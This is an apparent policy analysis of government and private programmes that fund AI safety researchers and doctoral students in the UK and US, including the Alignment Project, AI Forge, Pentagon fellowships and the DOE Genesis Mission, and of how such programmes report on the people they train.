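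The Alignment Project's main weakness as a training programme is that researchers can't rely on it continuing. In February the government expected to open a second round in the summer. By August the Institute said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). Both an economist deciding whether to take on a student in alignment and the student would want to know whether there will be another grant in three years.

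### Who pays and who chooses

Sixteen organisations fund the Alignment Project. Some are public, including the British research funder UKRI and bodies in Canada and Australia. Others are companies, such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, or private foundations and investors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

This makes it hard to say whether a student whose stipend comes from the fund is publicly or privately trained. Supporters of public grants can point out that a government agency created the programme and ran the competition, while critics can point out that private funders were willing to pay. They disagree partly about the meaning of "public funding", which usually involves both taxpayers' money and a public body choosing whom to support. In this programme, a public body chooses the recipients, but taxpayers provide only part of the money.

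Students' independence may depend more on who chooses the people and projects than on who provides the money. OpenAI makes these choices in its own fellowship, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals for the Alignment Project. OpenAI is also only one of the project's 16 funders, so a researcher who publishes something unwelcome about the company has not annoyed their only source of funding. OpenAI could still have some influence, since the Institute may not want to lose a fifth of its fund, but much less than an employer has.

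It is harder to judge whether the programme brought new money into the field. The fund grew by £12 million after the government launched it, and several of the new funders were private, so the government's money may have attracted theirs. But OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on other outside alignment research if the Institute had never asked. In that case, the government would have changed who chose the projects without increasing what OpenAI spent on the field. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, and OpenAI may not know either.

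Private funding has also outgrown the Alignment Project, so a government can no longer gain influence in this field by being the largest funder. When the Institute announced the project with £15 million, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, had spent less than that, about $12 million, on technical alignment and oversight the year before. In August 2026 alone, the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed nearly ten times the project's total of £27 million.

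### Money for individuals

The Trump administration also wants to change how federal research money reaches scientists. In July 2026 the White House set out a plan, *Science: A New Golden Age*, that favours individual researchers and fellowships over universities. In its October announcement, the Pentagon cited the plan's emphasis on individuals as a reason for expanding its scholarships.

The Pentagon has two programmes that fund students. SMART, which obliges graduates to work for the department, admitted more than 750 scholars this year, its largest cohort. The National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate fellowship (NDSEG) has no service obligation. It pays doctoral students' tuition and a stipend for up to three years and has made nearly 4,900 awards since 1989.

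There is a good case for funding AI safety students through portable fellowships of the kind Romer proposed, because a student who holds one can leave a supervisor who thinks the subject is a waste of time.

A fellow still needs a laboratory to work in, and three years of support cover just over half of a typical computing doctorate. Professors also need grants to pay the postdocs who help train students. If the government cut those grants to fund more fellowships, students would have more freedom to choose a laboratory, but the laboratories could offer them less.

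The number of students trained also depends on total federal research funding, which is due to fall in 2027. AI Forge's $40 million could support 200 students for a year. Roughly 4,600 computing doctoral students depend mainly on federal money, so a cut of less than 5 per cent in that support would remove as many places. The programme could therefore change what students work on while the total number of students fell.

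### The Genesis Mission

The federal government is spending far more on using AI than on making it safe. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research. According to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, the government has pledged $5 billion for this kind of work, and the department will spend $434 million across 297 grants in the programme's first year. That first-year spending is almost 11 times the figure for AI Forge.

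The Genesis Mission projects have little to do with AI safety. Those listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* include a computer model of a fusion device, a way of extracting rare-earth metals and a tool for designing enzymes. The closest to safety is probably a project at Argonne National Laboratory that uses AI to develop and verify scientific software. It would be a great exaggeration to count the whole programme as support for AI safety research.

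It may still produce people the field could recruit later. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, the physicist Mariel Pettee will study how large AI models learn from data across several areas of physics (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI*, 2026). A student who trains such models and works out why they fail will have learned much of what an interpretability researcher needs. But the first-stage grants last only nine months, so they are even less suited than AI Forge to supporting a new doctoral student.

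The department plans to start a fellowship in 2027 that would support 100 doctoral students. They would learn to use AI in their own science and do one internship at a national laboratory and another at a company. The department wants them to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven. It will give the money to universities and hold the universities responsible for delays, but students who take longer will keep their support.

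If that worked for AI safety, it would partly answer the objection that doctorates take too long. A student who started in September 2028 would finish in 2032 instead of 2034, and the cost would fall from $570,000 to $400,000 on the earlier assumptions. British students already complete doctorates in about four years. But a university that is penalised when students finish late might steer them towards projects that are sure to work, and many important questions in AI safety may take two years just to state properly.

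The department has set aside $20 million to launch the programme, or $200,000 per student. If each student costs $100,000 a year, that would cover half of a four-year doctorate, and the universities or a later budget would have to fund the rest.

### Bills on computing and access

Two pending bills would help students with things other than their living costs. One, the CREATE AI Act, backed by Cory Booker, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent in law. If it passes, Congress will still have to fund the resource each year.

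The Expanding AI Voices Act would have NSF support AI research and education at a wider range of universities, including those that now do little of it. That could bring in students who would otherwise never meet an AI researcher. But the act isn't aimed at safety, and a university would be free to spend the money on courses in applied machine learning.

NSF announced regional computing hubs in August 2026 without waiting for either bill. The hubs, run with state and local governments, are meant to give researchers, students and educators more computing power (NSF). They could help a good deal if someone at a small university has a stipend but no computing power, though they would do less for someone who needs to study the internals of a frontier model.

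A stronger public testing body might give researchers more of that access, and somewhere to work afterwards. AI Forge's third partner is poorly placed to provide either. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a center that has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. At an illustrative $250,000 per employee, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

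### Counting the trainees

The programmes that give money to students tend to report on people. The programmes that give it to research projects mostly do not.

| Programme | Support | Published figures on people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project for 12 months (first round) | None |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million per project | None |
| Canada's AI safety projects at CIFAR | $100,000 per project for one year | Up to two postdocs per project |
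| NDSEG | Tuition and stipend for up to three years | Nearly 4,900 fellowships; 90% of graduates work in research and development |
| SMART | Tuition and stipend, then government work | More than 6,500 scholarships; 91% complete the programme |
| Genesis Mission fellowship | Planned for 2027 | 100 places |

The Pentagon's percentages are less impressive than they look. Most people who finish a doctorate in engineering probably go into research and development anyway, and SMART scholars have a reason to finish because dropping out would leave them with debts. Neither figure shows how many people worked on AI safety. Outsiders can at least judge whether 90 per cent is a good result, but they cannot assess the Alignment Project's students or even tell whether it has any.

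DARPA could easily collect better figures. Teams that apply to AI Forge have to estimate how many people they need in each role, though they don't have to name the students. DARPA will therefore have these estimates before any project begins, and could publish the total for the winners. A year later, it could ask the professors how many of the students were new to the subject and how many were still working on it.

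The Alignment Project could also track the students of the roughly 40 shortlisted applicants it did not fund. AI Forge will soon have applicants who narrowly miss funding in every round too, and the two programmes cover enough of the same subjects to pool their records.
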